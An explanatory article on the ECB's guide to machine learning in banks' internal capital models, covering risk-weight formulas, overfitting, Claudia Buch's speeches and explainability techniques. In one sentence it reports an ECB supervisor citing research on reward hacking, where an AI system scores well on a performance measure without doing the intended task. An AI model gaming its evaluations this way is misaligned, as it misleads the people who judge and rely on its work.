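# Claudia Buch and the ECB on machine learning in banks' risk models

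## What are banks' internal models, and why does machine learning in them concern the ECB?

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy for the euro area and also supervises the area's largest banks through a separate arm, ECB Banking Supervision, in which national authorities take part. Many of these banks calculate how much capital they need with their own statistical models, called internal models, which EU law lets them do only with the ECB's permission. In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, which explains how it judges them. Claudia Buch, a German economist, chairs the Supervisory Board of ECB Banking Supervision and has spoken publicly about AI in banks. She speaks as the holder of that office, so her statements don't have the same standing as the guide, which the ECB adopted as an institution.

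### Standard risk weights and a bank's own estimates

A bank's capital, which the law calls own funds, is mainly the money its shareholders paid in and the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. The own funds requirements are the minimum that a bank must hold against its risks, and the basic one is 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates that total by multiplying each loan by a risk weight and adding up the results. A loan of €100,000 with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50,000 and so needs €4,000 of own funds. The bank must also meet further requirements and buffers.

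The Basel Framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is the international standard behind the EU's rules. It sets out two methods for determining a loan's risk weight. Under the standardised approach, the bank looks up a fixed weight for each type of loan. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank estimates its borrowers' risk itself and puts the estimates into a prescribed formula.

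The two most important of these estimates are probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD), both defined in the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, as amended in 2024. PD is the probability that a borrower defaults within one year. LGD is the share of the amount outstanding at default that the bank loses. If a household defaults on a mortgage and the bank recovers 80% of the debt by selling the home, the LGD is 20%. For retail loans such as mortgages, an IRB bank must estimate both. For loans to other banks and to large companies, the law sets the LGD and the bank estimates only the PD.

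Internal models are widespread among the "significant" banks, the legal term for those that the ECB supervises directly. According to the ECB's (2025) press release on its revised guide, internal models covered about 60% of these banks' credit risk in June 2024, measured by risk-weighted amounts, and standardised approaches covered the other 40%. Credit risk made up about 83% of the banks' total risk-weighted amounts. Internal models for credit risk alone therefore determined roughly half of the total used to calculate their capital requirements.

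### The formula for a mortgage

For a residential mortgage that is not in default, Article 154 of the Regulation gives the risk weight (RW) as:

RW = 12.5 × LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

N is the standard normal distribution function, so N(x) is the probability that a normal random variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is at or below x. G is the inverse of N. R is a correlation that measures how much borrowers get into trouble together, and the law sets it at 0.15 for loans with a home as collateral. If R were zero, a very large portfolio would have the same default rate every year, and the bracket would be zero. But a recession hits many households at once, so some years are far worse than the average.

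The long term inside the bracket is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, hence the 0.999. The formula then subtracts the ordinary default rate, PD, because risk weights address only unexpected losses and a bank deals with expected losses separately, as the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter explains. Multiplying by LGD turns defaults into losses. The factor 12.5 is the reciprocal of 8%, so applying the 8% requirement cancels it and leaves the unexpected loss as the capital charge.

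Here is the result for €1 billion of mortgages with an LGD of 20%:

| PD | Default rate in the bad year | Risk weight | 8% requirement | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.7% | 15.6% | about €12.5 million | €1 million |
| 1% | 11.0% | 25.1% | about €20 million | €2 million |

The Basel Committee's table *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) confirms the arithmetic. It lists mortgage risk weights of 35.08% and 56.40% for the same two PDs at an LGD of 45%, which scale down to 15.6% and 25.1% at an LGD of 20%.

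A bank that estimates its PD at 0.5% when the true figure is 1% thus holds €12.5 million when it should hold €20 million. Under the formula's assumptions, a large portfolio with a true PD of 1% will still have a default rate of 0.5% or less in about 45 years out of 100, because a few very bad years pull the average up. A run of years with few defaults is therefore weak evidence for the lower estimate, and the bank may discover the shortfall only in the recession that the capital was meant to cover.

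### Model risk, and what machine learning adds

This danger is called model risk. The Regulation defines it as the risk of loss from decisions based mainly on the output of internal models, where the cause is an error in a model's design, development, parameter estimation, implementation, use or monitoring. In the current version of its guide, the ECB (2026) adds that a flawed model can also lead a bank to underestimate its own funds requirements, which is the consequence that matters most to a supervisor.

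Banks have a reason to prefer low estimates, since a lower capital requirement leaves them more capital for lending or dividends. The law therefore requires supervisors to set conditions that stop a bank from phasing in the IRB approach only where it cuts the requirement. The law also sets floors for some estimates. For a loan to a company, the PD used in the formula must be at least 0.05%, even if the bank's model produces a lower figure.

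The size of the problem in practice is harder to pin down, but the ECB's targeted review of internal models provides good evidence. Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. According to its announcement, carried by the trade site Finadium, the review produced more than 5,000 findings for banks to remedy and raised risk-weighted assets by €275 billion over three years. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion of additional required capital. Some of the increase probably reflects a more uniform reading of the rules, which was also an aim of the review, rather than the correction of bad estimates. Still, the correction was upwards, and the review took place before the guide had a section on machine learning.

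Machine learning can lower a bank's capital requirement even when the average PD stays the same, because the formula's risk weight rises by less and less as PD increases. Suppose a bank's model assigns every loan in a mortgage portfolio the same PD of 1.3%. At an LGD of 20%, the Basel table implies a risk weight of 29.8%. If a model that better distinguishes between borrowers splits them into two halves, one with a PD of 0.1% and the other with 2.5%, the average PD is still 1.3%, but the average risk weight drops to 24.7%. On €1 billion of loans, the capital requirement falls from €23.8 million to €19.8 million.

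If the two halves really differ that much, the lower figure is the better one, which is a fair argument for letting banks use stronger techniques. But a model can also find differences that exist only by chance in its training data, an error called overfitting. The bank would then hold 17% less capital for the portfolio even though the risk hadn't fallen. Machine learning techniques are good at finding fine distinctions among borrowers, both real and spurious, but the resulting models are harder to interpret than traditional ones, so it is harder to tell which kind they have found. The ECB therefore gave the new section two aims, that such models should be adequately explainable and that their performance should justify their complexity.

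### Who approves a model, and what Buch's office decides

Buch has chaired the ECB's Supervisory Board since January 2024. She was previously Vice-President of the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, from 2014, and before that a professor of economics at Tübingen and Magdeburg, according to the ECB's *Chair of the Supervisory Board* page. She is the third Chair, after Danièle Nouy and Andrea Enria. Her five-year term is not renewable (ECB, 2023) and runs to the end of 2028. The Board also includes a Vice-Chair, four ECB representatives and the representatives of the national supervisors. It meets about every three weeks, according to Banco de España.

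Buch's Supervisory Board prepares draft decisions on banks' models, but neither she nor the Board formally approves the models. Under the procedure described on the ECB's *Decision-making* page, a bank has the right to comment before the ECB adopts any decision that affects it. The draft then goes to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, of which Buch is not a member. The decision stands unless the Council objects within a set period. If it does, the Board has to submit a new draft.

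Some narrower questions are decided at a lower level. Under *Decision (EU) 2021/1442 of the European Central Bank* (2021), heads of work units inside the ECB may, for instance, permit a bank to return a portfolio to a simpler approach if the bank meets set criteria. A refusal still has to go through the Board and the Council.

Supervisors do most of the practical work earlier, when they examine the model. In a March press release, the ECB (2026) reported 74 on-site investigations of internal models during 2025. More than 90% of them followed a bank's request for a first approval or for a material change to a model already in use, which also needs the ECB's consent.

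### The guide and its legal status

The guide began in February 2017 as a working document for the targeted review. After consulting on separate chapters, the ECB combined them into one guide in October 2019. A revision in February 2024 covered climate-related risks, among other things, and explained how a bank can return to the standardised approach.

The ECB added the machine learning section in the version of 28 July 2025. In the accompanying questions and answers, the ECB (2025) said it issued a new edition because the Regulation was amended in 2024 and because banks wanted more clarity on some topics, including machine learning. It held no public consultation this time, but it presented the main changes to banks at virtual roundtables in late 2024 and made some adjustments after hearing their views. The current version, of 26 June 2026, left the machine learning section unchanged. The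 ECB removed only the material on credit conversion factors (estimates of how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting), because the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, is preparing its own guidelines on them.

The guide is not formally binding. The ECB describes it as an account of how it understands existing law and intends to apply it, and states in the foreword that readers should not take it as going beyond that law. The ECB uses "best practice" to mean a way of complying that it considers sound, but a bank may comply in another way. On the day of the latest revision, the ECB (2026) repeated that none of its supervisory publications "create new legal obligations".

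That is legally accurate but understates the guide's influence. The ECB wrote it for its own supervisory teams as well as for banks, and its website describes the guide as the backbone of its method for supervising internal models. A bank may legally depart from the guide, but it must persuade the ECB, which both wrote the guide and decides on the application. A bank planning a machine learning model therefore has good reason to treat the section as the list of questions it will have to answer.

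### What counts as machine learning

The ECB acknowledges in the guide that machine learning has no uniform definition and that its boundary with traditional techniques is blurred, so it adopts what it calls a practitioner's view. For the guide's purposes, machine learning techniques are highly complex techniques of statistical approximation that rely on a large number of parameters, can represent highly non-linear functions, or may need large amounts of training data. They are also hard to explain or interpret, and some can process unstructured data such as text.

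A footnote explicitly excludes linear and logistic regression from the definition. Logistic regression has long been a standard tool for estimating PDs. It multiplies each risk driver (an input such as income or past arrears) by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights show whether each input raises or lowers the estimate. But in a model that averages hundreds of decision trees, the effect of income may depend on the borrower's age, region and payment history, so no single number expresses it.

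The section applies only to the models that banks use to calculate own funds requirements, known as Pillar 1 models. It does not cover banks' other uses of AI, such as customer chatbots or fraud filters. It applies to Pillar 1 models for every type of risk, though the ECB drafted it mainly with credit risk in mind.

Some models are hard to classify. A single small decision tree is not a regression, but it would be odd to call it hard to explain, since a loan officer could follow it on paper. A logistic regression with a thousand inputs has many parameters but is exempt. The classification matters because the ECB treats the use of machine learning as a factor that makes a model more complex and more likely to count as material, which brings closer validation and more reporting to management. The ECB makes the boundary less sharp by asking for treatment proportionate to the model's complexity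 and to where the model uses the technique. It expressly includes techniques that a bank uses only to prepare data or to challenge its main model. So the section still applies when a bank uses a neural network to condense account histories into one score and then feeds that score into an ordinary logistic regression.

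## What has Claudia Buch said about AI in banks, and what has the ECB found there?

Buch has spoken about AI in banks mainly in connection with competitiveness, dependence on outside technology firms and cyberattacks. Her most relevant remarks for internal models are about the limits of any tool that relies on past data, but she did not apply them to machine learning. Better sources on AI models in lending are speeches by two of her colleagues on the Supervisory Board, and workshops in which 13 banks described their systems to supervisors.

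### Digital finance and the risk assessment paradox

Buch mentioned AI only in passing in *Digital Finance* (2024), a speech she gave at a Bundesbank symposium on 22 March 2024, less than three months into her term. She said it could change basic functions of banks, such as overcoming their lack of information about borrowers. She asked whether digitalisation makes banks safer or riskier and left the answer open. Stronger competition may squeeze banks' margins and tempt them into riskier business. But banks with market power can charge higher interest rates, and their borrowers may then choose riskier projects. The concrete dangers she named were cyberattacks and reliance on a few technology providers.

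Buch also said the rules for banks are technologically neutral, because regulators don't know better than the market which technology works best. The guide's machine learning section fits this principle a little awkwardly, since it sets expectations for one family of techniques. The two are compatible only if the ECB set those expectations because of the particular risk these techniques create, and not because it prefers older ones.

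In her first speech as Chair, in February 2024, Buch said that the current uncertainty "cannot be captured by classical risk models", according to PYMNTS's *EU Bank Watchdog Warns Lenders of Once ‘Inconceivable’ Risks*. That June, in *Current challenges in supervision*, Buch (2024) described what she called the risk assessment paradox. Banks and supervisors most need to look ahead when conditions are changing, but their tools rely on data from before the change and so may be least useful then. She distinguished risk, which a bank can estimate from its record of past defaults, from uncertainty, which involves variables that are hard to quantify. For instance, a credit model will miss the effects of climate change if no climate-related losses occurred in the years it covers.

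In her speech *Financial stability, supervision and regulation* (2025), given at the BIS Innovation Summit on 10 September, Buch said that AI would probably speed up the changes that digital innovation had already brought to finance. She also warned that people extrapolate from the recent past and underestimate weaknesses in the financial system. She was arguing against looser regulation, but the warning applies equally to statistical models.

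Buch returned to the paradox in her keynote *Evidence-based supervision* on 9 December 2025. She said it had become more relevant because some geopolitical scenarios that had seemed abstract a year earlier had since materialised. She thought banks should still use models, but should use several kinds, compare the results and apply judgement. One of her examples was the reverse stress test the ECB planned for 2026. The usual stress test gives every bank the same crisis and measures how much capital it loses. In the reverse test, the ECB would set the loss and ask each bank which events could cause it. She mentioned AI in the keynote only as a tool for supervisors and researchers, for example to translate and analyse large numbers of documents.

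### A default model trained in calm years

Buch has not said what her argument implies for machine learning, so any implication is an inference. She came close in a June 2024 speech, when she pointed out that government support had kept credit losses low during the pandemic recession, so credit risk models may misjudge the effects of the next shock.

Suppose a bank trains a model on loans to small firms from 2015 to 2022. The data include a deep recession with few defaults. Many restaurants that lost half their revenue in 2020 kept paying their loans because the state covered part of their costs. The model may therefore learn that a collapse in revenue is only a weak sign of default. In a later recession without such support, it would assign low probabilities of default to some of the firms most likely to fail.

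A more powerful technique can't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the data. In one respect, a decision tree performs worse than a logistic regression. The tree sorts borrowers into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each group the default rate of similar past borrowers. If no household in the training data owed more than six times its income, one that owes nine times its income gets the same PD as one that owes six. A logistic regression would at least keep raising the PD, though perhaps by the wrong amount. The usual test on borrowers outside the training data wouldn't reveal the problem if those borrowers came from the same calm years.

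EU law reduces the danger by requiring banks to base PDs on long-run average default rates. This can correct the overall level of the estimates if the record includes bad years, but it does not correct the ranking of borrowers.

Buch has discussed another remedy, the overlay, in which a bank adjusts a model's output for risks that its data don't reflect. She was talking about provisions, the sums that banks set aside for expected losses under the accounting standard IFRS 9, not about capital requirements. She criticised "umbrella" overlays that treat all sectors alike. A trade disruption may threaten exporters while hardly affecting GDP, so a uniform adjustment underestimates the risk of the borrowers in most trouble. A bank that corrected a machine learning model with one flat margin would probably make the same mistake.

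### Competitiveness and cyber risk in 2026

Buch mentioned AI in only one sentence of her statement to the European Parliament on 18 March 2026, *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs* (2026), saying that banks use it to improve their services and become more efficient. She said more about the approval of internal models. The ECB is standardising this process so that it can deal faster with cases that hardly affect a bank's resilience and give complex ones more attention. Machine learning models will probably count as complex, since the ECB treats machine learning as a source of complexity.

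At the next hearing, on 2 July 2026, Buch shifted her emphasis to attackers. Her statement, also titled *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs* (2026), warned that new large language models make advanced cyber tools faster and more accessible and leave defenders less time to respond. She called for strong IT governance and sound outsourcing arrangements. She also defended the output floor, which limits how far internal models can push a bank's capital requirement below the standardised result, as a safeguard against underestimated risk. She linked this point about model risk to general uncertainty, not to AI.

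Five days later, Buch wrote to the chief executives of all significant banks and called for immediate measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). The ECB also asked every bank it supervises for an action plan by the end of October.

On 22 September 2026, Buch gave a keynote in Amsterdam, *Digital innovation* (2026), on whether new technology hinders or boosts banks' business models. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper for her 9 November meeting with the Eurogroup, the finance ministers of the euro area, covers the same theme. In it, the ECB describes AI as a driver of competitiveness and a potential risk to financial stability. It lists credit assessment among banks' uses of AI, but the dangers it then discusses are dependence on outside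 providers and cyberattacks. It estimates banks' lending to AI-related firms at about €62 billion, or 1.2% of their committed corporate exposures.

Nearly everything Buch says about AI in these statements concerns cyber risk, outsourcing or competitiveness. She did not raise the possibility in either hearing that an AI model might misjudge borrowers. The emphasis is understandable, since a cyberattack can stop a bank's payments within hours, while a bad PD estimate may take years to show.

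### How many banks use AI, and for what

More than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI, which produces text or other content. The ECB gives both figures in the Eurogroup overview, citing Buch's September speech. In July, Buch had said that more than 85% of banks used AI and that over 40% of banks considered at least one use highly relevant to their business.

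These shares count any use of AI, so a bank whose lawyers summarise contracts with a chatbot counts the same as one that scores mortgage applicants with a neural network. Credit scoring with AI is much rarer. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) states in its annex that ten of the workshop participants used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of the significant banks that reported such a use in production. That implies a total of about 15 banks, or roughly one in seven of the 110 significant banks covered by the ECB's data for 2024. The same calculation gives about 38 banks for fraud detection.

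Even the figure of 15 banks is not a count of approved internal models, because a bank may score loan applicants with a model that it does not use to calculate its capital requirement. The ECB gives no figure for machine learning in approved models in either the annex or the article it accompanies. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing from the headline figure of 90% about how much bank capital depends on machine learning.

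### What the banks reported about credit scoring

The ECB held the workshops between May and August 2025 with 13 banks from nine European countries. Each lasted three to four hours and covered questions the bank had received in advance. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) summarised the results in *AI’s impact on banking*, published in the ECB's Supervision Newsletter.

For credit scoring, the banks mainly used models built from decision trees. Neural networks were more common in fraud detection. No bank used generative AI to score credit; they cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. Most had developed their scoring models in-house, though they often hosted them with cloud providers. Many ran the new models alongside older tools, at least at first. People generally made the final decision, except on small retail loans, which some banks approved automatically.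 None of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment.

The banks reported more accurate predictions and lower default rates but had difficulty putting a financial value on the benefits. Six described their credit-scoring systems as fully explainable and three as partially explainable. Those answers are weak evidence, because the banks did not agree on what explainability means. Some could state which risk drivers had influenced a result but not how the model had reached it. Singh and colleagues also found that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some models work internally.

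Data management was another weakness. Several banks were considering extending their data rules to AI, but only a few reported applying data management standards effectively and adapting them to AI models. About half of the banks had set up dedicated AI policies or committees, but the ECB noted that nobody had yet measured whether these work.

Singh and colleagues caution against generalising from so small a sample. For credit scoring, though, the sample covered about two-thirds of the banks known to use AI in production, so the larger problem is that the banks were describing themselves to their own supervisor. They had reason to present their controls favourably, which makes the weaknesses they admitted more credible than the strengths they claimed. The ECB states that the results are not a supervisory assessment.

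### What Machado and Montagner added

Two ECB representatives on the Supervisory Board went further than Buch in February 2026. One of them, Pedro Machado, said in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026) that technical documentation alone doesn't make a model explainable. Decision-makers must understand what drives its output, risk managers must be able to challenge it, and auditors must be able to review it independently. He argued that a bank doesn't truly control a model if it can't explain the model's behaviour in terms useful for decisions.

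Machado treated biased data as a risk to banks' safety as well as to fairness. If a bank's past data make one group of customers look safer than it is, the bank will underprice loans to that group and may lend it too much. He criticised banks that divide responsibility for AI among IT staff, data scientists, business units and control functions without making anyone clearly accountable.

Patrick Montagner, in *Encouraging innovation, managing risks* (2026), argued that banks can't rely on testing a system before they introduce it. He cited research by the AI company Anthropic on reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a performance measure without doing the intended task. His conclusion that banks need continuous monitoring is sound, but the example suits systems that act towards a goal better than a credit model that stays fixed after training. A credit model is more likely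 to fail because its borrowers have changed since it was trained.

### Could many banks make the same mistake?

Another danger is visible only when banks are considered together. ECB President Christine Lagarde warned in a speech in late September 2026 that firms relying on similar AI models could react in the same way (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), published in the ECB's Financial Stability Review in November, raises a related concern. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the article warns that shared technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, and that institutions depend on a small group of AI and cloud providers.

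Most of the banks in the workshops had built their own credit-scoring models instead of buying the same one, which is some reassurance that they won't all make the same mistakes. But separate models can still share an error if they are trained on data from the same period. Models trained on the pandemic years would all have learned from a recession with few defaults. If they then underestimated the risk of the same borrowers, the banks using them would run short of capital at the same time.

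## How must a bank justify and explain a machine learning model?

A bank applying for approval of a machine learning model has to justify its data, development method and the model's complexity, and explain the resulting estimates. The guide's wording shows how binding each requirement is. The ECB writes "must" where the Capital Requirements Regulation imposes a duty, and "should" or "expects" where it gives its own reading of what the law implies. Anything it calls "best practice" is optional. Most of the requirements below are expectations.

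### Data and labels

A model learns to predict defaults from records of past borrowers, and some of those records depend on staff judgement. A borrower counts as in default when a payment is long overdue or when staff consider full repayment unlikely. The ECB expects banks to give staff clear guidelines for these judgements and to check regularly that different people label similar cases consistently. If one regional office declares struggling firms in default earlier than another, a model may learn that the first region is riskier when only the labelling differs. The ECB's expectation covers every internal model, but a machine learning model can pick up the difference even if the bank leaves the region out, because it can infer the region from a combination of other inputs.

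The ECB also expects a bank to do an extra exploratory analysis of any data it feeds into a machine learning technique, covering data formats, missing values and possible sources of bias. Missing values matter because a model can treat a blank as information. If branch staff often skip the income field for long-standing customers, the model may learn that a blank is a sign of a safe borrower. That stops being true once the bank opens an online channel, where applicants leave the field blank for other reasons.

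For synthetic (artificially generated) and unstructured data, the ECB considers it best practice for banks to set standards in line with common practice or peer-reviewed research. Synthetic data can help because defaults are rare. In *Machine Learning Applications in Credit Risk Prediction*, a working paper of Turkey's central bank, Bolukbas and Tok (2025) tried methods such as SMOTE, which creates artificial defaulters by blending the characteristics of real ones. But if a bank raises the share of defaulters in its training data from 2% to 50% this way, the model's raw PDs will be far too high, and the bank has to scale them down.

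Banks rarely use unstructured data in internal models. The European Banking Authority (EBA) consulted the industry on the subject in its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021). In its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* (2022), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, gave the example of a component that assesses the text of annual reports as part of the rating of large companies. The EBA's follow-up report, *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023), recommended that banks avoid such data where conventional data predict about as well.

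### Hyperparameters, test samples and random seeds

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers fix before training, such as the maximum number of questions a decision tree uses to assign a PD. A tree with more questions nearly always fits its training data better, so developers can't use that fit to choose the number. The ECB therefore expects banks to identify all relevant hyperparameters and to choose the values that work best on new data, unless they can justify another method. They should measure this on a sample independent of the training sample.

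The ECB asks for test data that are independent of both the training and the choice of hyperparameters when internal validators later check the model. Independent data are needed because if a bank tries 500 settings and keeps the best one, that setting's score is partly due to luck and overstates how well the model will do on new borrowers.

The bank should also document the model so that someone else can rebuild it. This is harder than with a logistic regression, because many machine learning techniques involve chance. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees and trains each on a random selection of the data. Two runs can produce slightly different models, which may put the same borrower in different rating grades. The ECB expects banks to store the seeds that generate the random numbers and, for some techniques, the exact order of the records. This expectation rests on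 Article 171 of the Regulation, which requires a bank's documentation to allow third parties to understand and replicate how it assigned loans to grades.

### Why safe-looking borrowers can get PDs that are too low

Banks usually estimate probabilities of default (PDs) in two steps. A model first ranks borrowers by risk so that the bank can sort them into grades. The bank then sets each grade's PD from the default rate of past borrowers in that grade. In a footnote, the ECB says that banks commonly use the same data for both steps and warns that this can bias the PDs if the ranking comes from machine learning.

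The bias arises because a model ranks the borrowers it was trained on better than new ones, having partly memorised who defaulted. Suppose that, among 20,000 past borrowers, the three self-employed dentists who moved house in March all defaulted. The model may put anyone with that profile in the high-risk grade, though the coincidence won't help it rank next year's applicants.

In the invented example below, 400 of the 20,000 borrowers defaulted, and the model sorts them into two grades of 10,000:

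| Grade | Defaults in the training data | PD the bank sets | Default rate of new borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50 | 0.5% | 1% |
| High risk | 350 | 3.5% | 3% |

The bank's PD for the low-risk grade is half of what it should be. A check of the overall level doesn't reveal this, because the average PD of 2% is correct. Comparing each grade's PD with its default rate in the same data doesn't reveal it either, because the bank calculated one from the other.

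If these are mortgages worth €1 billion, split equally between the grades and with an LGD of 20%, the 8% requirement comes to about €28.0 million instead of €29.9 million. The overstated PD in the risky grade offsets only part of the error, because risk weights rise more slowly at higher PDs.

The ECB expects banks to assess this bias and deal with it, but leaves the method to them. A bank can, for example, divide the data into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no borrower is scored by a model trained on that borrower's outcome. This works well for mortgages and credit cards but is harder for loans to large companies, where a bank may have only a few dozen defaults to divide. One respondent to the EBA consultation raised this problem with low-default portfolios.

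### Is the extra accuracy worth the complexity?

The ECB expects a bank to justify its model's complexity and to avoid complexity it doesn't need. Better predictions, more efficient decisions, better steering of risk or the bank's other organisational objectives can justify complexity. The ECB does not list a lower capital requirement as a justification. Its test is somewhat broader than the one the EBA recommended in 2023, which allowed additional complexity only for a significant improvement in prediction.

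Recent studies mostly find such an improvement, but its size varies widely. Researchers often measure it with ROC-AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*Learning probability of default and stress testing* (Nocciola and Scaglioni, August 2026), an ECB working paper that gives only its authors' views, compares a random forest with logistic regression. *Credit Risk Assessment with Stacked Machine Learning* (Columba, Cugliari and Di Virgilio, 2026) tests several techniques against the statistical model that the Bank of Italy uses to rate firms whose loans serve as collateral in monetary policy. The consultancy iason gives the paper's figures in a 2026 summary with the same title.

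| Study | Data | Comparison | Gain in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocciola and Scaglioni | 10,000 European firms | Random forest against logistic regression | ROC-AUC 0.967 against 0.917 |
| Bolukbas and Tok | 1.2 million observations of Turkish firms, 2018–2023 | Best model against logistic regression | 4.9 percentage points of ROC-AUC |
| Columba and colleagues | Over 2.5 million observations of Italian firms, 2014–2023 | Tree-based models against the existing statistical model | 2.3 to 3.3 points with financial data, 0.5 to 1.5 with credit behaviour |

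The largest gain in the table probably overstates what a bank could expect. Nocciola and Scaglioni count a firm as in default when its cash and operating inflows don't cover its financial expenses in a quarter, which isn't the regulatory definition, and their strongest predictors are earlier values of similar quantities. Their logistic regression also produced technical warnings at some forecast horizons, so a bank's own specialists might have built a stronger benchmark. On the Brier score, which measures errors in the predicted probabilities, the random forest was only slightly better, at 0.020 against 0.022. The Brier score matters because capital requirements depend on the level of a PD as well as on the ranking of borrowers.

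They did find one advantage that bears on Claudia Buch's worry about models trained on calm years. In the adverse scenario of the EU's 2023 stress test, the random forest's average PD roughly doubled within a year, while the logistic regression reacted much less. The increase was about as large as the rise in defaults during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The data went back to 2001, including that crisis, so a tree-based model can evidently react strongly to a recession if its training data include one.

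The Italian results may be closer to what a bank would gain. The improvement was smallest for the part of the model that uses firms' credit behaviour, and a bank usually has good records of how its own customers repay. More complex models aren't reliably more accurate. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that models combining many decision trees consistently beat logistic regression. But *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default* (Alonso and Carbó, 2021), a Bank of Spain study, found that the most complex techniques, such as neural networks, don't necessarily predict better.

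The ECB sets no minimum for how much a machine learning model must improve on the alternative. A bank with an improvement of half a point therefore can't know in advance whether that is enough, and would do well to show other benefits too.

### A small gain in accuracy, a large saving in capital

Even a modest improvement in ranking can sharply reduce a bank's capital requirement. The best evidence is from the Bank of Spain study, in which Alonso and Carbó used nearly 75,000 loans from a large Spanish bank. They trained two models on about 60,000 of the loans and used them to predict the probability of default for the other 15,000. The models were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and Lasso, a form of logistic regression that limits the weight of unhelpful inputs.

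They sorted those 15,000 loans into 50 groups by PD, then merged groups until the loans within each had similar risk and the groups differed from one another, as supervisors require. This left six groups for Lasso and eight for XGBoost. Lasso had also given a disproportionate number of loans a PD of about 1.5%, while XGBoost had given those loans different PDs. Because of the shape of the risk-weight formula, XGBoost's finer distinctions cut the capital requirement by 12.4% to 17%, depending on the type of loan.

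The loans were the same, so the bank's actual risk was too. Alonso and Carbó formed their groups from loans that the models had not trained on, so the saving doesn't come from the bias that the ECB describes in its footnote. XGBoost's PDs were also closer to the observed default rates, so the lower requirement may be the more accurate one, at least for the period the data cover. But the result is for one bank. It also gives banks a strong reason to favour a complex model even when it predicts only slightly better, which is a good argument for making them justify the complexity on other grounds.

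### "Plausible and intuitive" estimates

The law requires risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive" and to rest on material risk drivers. The inputs must also form a reasonable and effective basis for the prediction. The ECB infers that banks have more to justify when they include more risk drivers, and expects them to ask experts from the business side whether each driver makes economic sense. A model with 400 inputs therefore needs far more work than a logistic regression with 15, and some of its inputs may have no convincing explanation.

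Researchers have suggested ways to reduce this burden. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes machine learning models with fewer inputs. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) instead proposes turning credit variables into mathematical functions and feeding them into a form of logistic regression. This model would probably fall outside the ECB's definition of machine learning, which excludes generalised linear models.

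Where the link between inputs and output isn't straightforward, the ECB expects banks to use a set of explainability techniques. These should show how much each risk driver contributes across all predictions and how the output changes as that driver changes. They should also show what the key drivers contributed to each individual prediction. The explanations should be at least "robust, accurate and actionable". The ECB defines only "actionable", which means that the person who receives the explanation could act on it, for example by overriding a rating.

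The explanation should also suit its user. A loan officer may need to know why one customer got a PD of 8%, while a board member needs to know which drivers matter most across the portfolio and how complex the model is.

### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

The ECB doesn't prescribe a technique for explaining models. In the EBA consultation, which had only 14 respondents, 40% named Shapley values, the most common choice. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In a credit model, the risk drivers are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

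Take an invented model with two drivers. The average PD is 2%. For a particular borrower, knowing only the income gives a PD of 3%, knowing only the past arrears gives 5%, and knowing both gives 8%. How much of the increase of 6 percentage points is due to income? The answer depends on which driver comes first:

| Order | Income adds | Arrears add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1 point (2% to 3%) | 5 points (3% to 8%) |
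| Arrears first | 3 points (5% to 8%) | 3 points (2% to 5%) |
| Average | 2 points | 4 points |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so income contributes 2 points and arrears 4. Added to the average PD of 2%, these contributions give the prediction of 8%. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) treats this property as a guarantee that the method fully decomposes a prediction. To see which drivers matter most overall, a bank can average the size of each driver's contribution across all borrowers. The method can therefore provide both the overall and the individual explanations that the ECB asks for.

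### Can a bank trust the explanation?

The contributions always add up to the right total, but their sizes can depend on a technical choice. To calculate a PD from income alone, the tool has to fill in values for arrears, which it can draw from all borrowers or only from those with a similar income. If people with low incomes have arrears more often, the second method counts some of the risk from arrears as part of the effect of income. In the example, the PD might then be 4.5% with income alone and 5.5% with arrears alone. Income would contribute 2.5 percentage points and arrears 3.5, although neither the model nor the borrower has changed. Each result is correct for the method used, so two banks with identical models could give different explanations.

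Explanations can also be unstable. *RoSHAP* (2026) cites earlier research in which uncertainty in a model's predictions carried over to the explanations, especially for cases unlike the training data. This is a problem for banks because loan officers are most likely to need explanations for unusual borrowers. A bank can test for instability with the method in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025). It would train 100 credit card default models that differ only in their random seed, then check whether the explanation tool ranks the risk drivers consistently.

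A stable explanation can still mislead people about cause and effect. Nocciola and Scaglioni found that high financial expenses usually raised a firm's predicted probability of default but lowered it for some firms. They suggest those firms may be larger or have better access to credit. This is plausible, but an expert can find a plausible explanation for almost any result. The economic rationale the ECB demands is a stronger check if experts say what they expect before they see the model's output.

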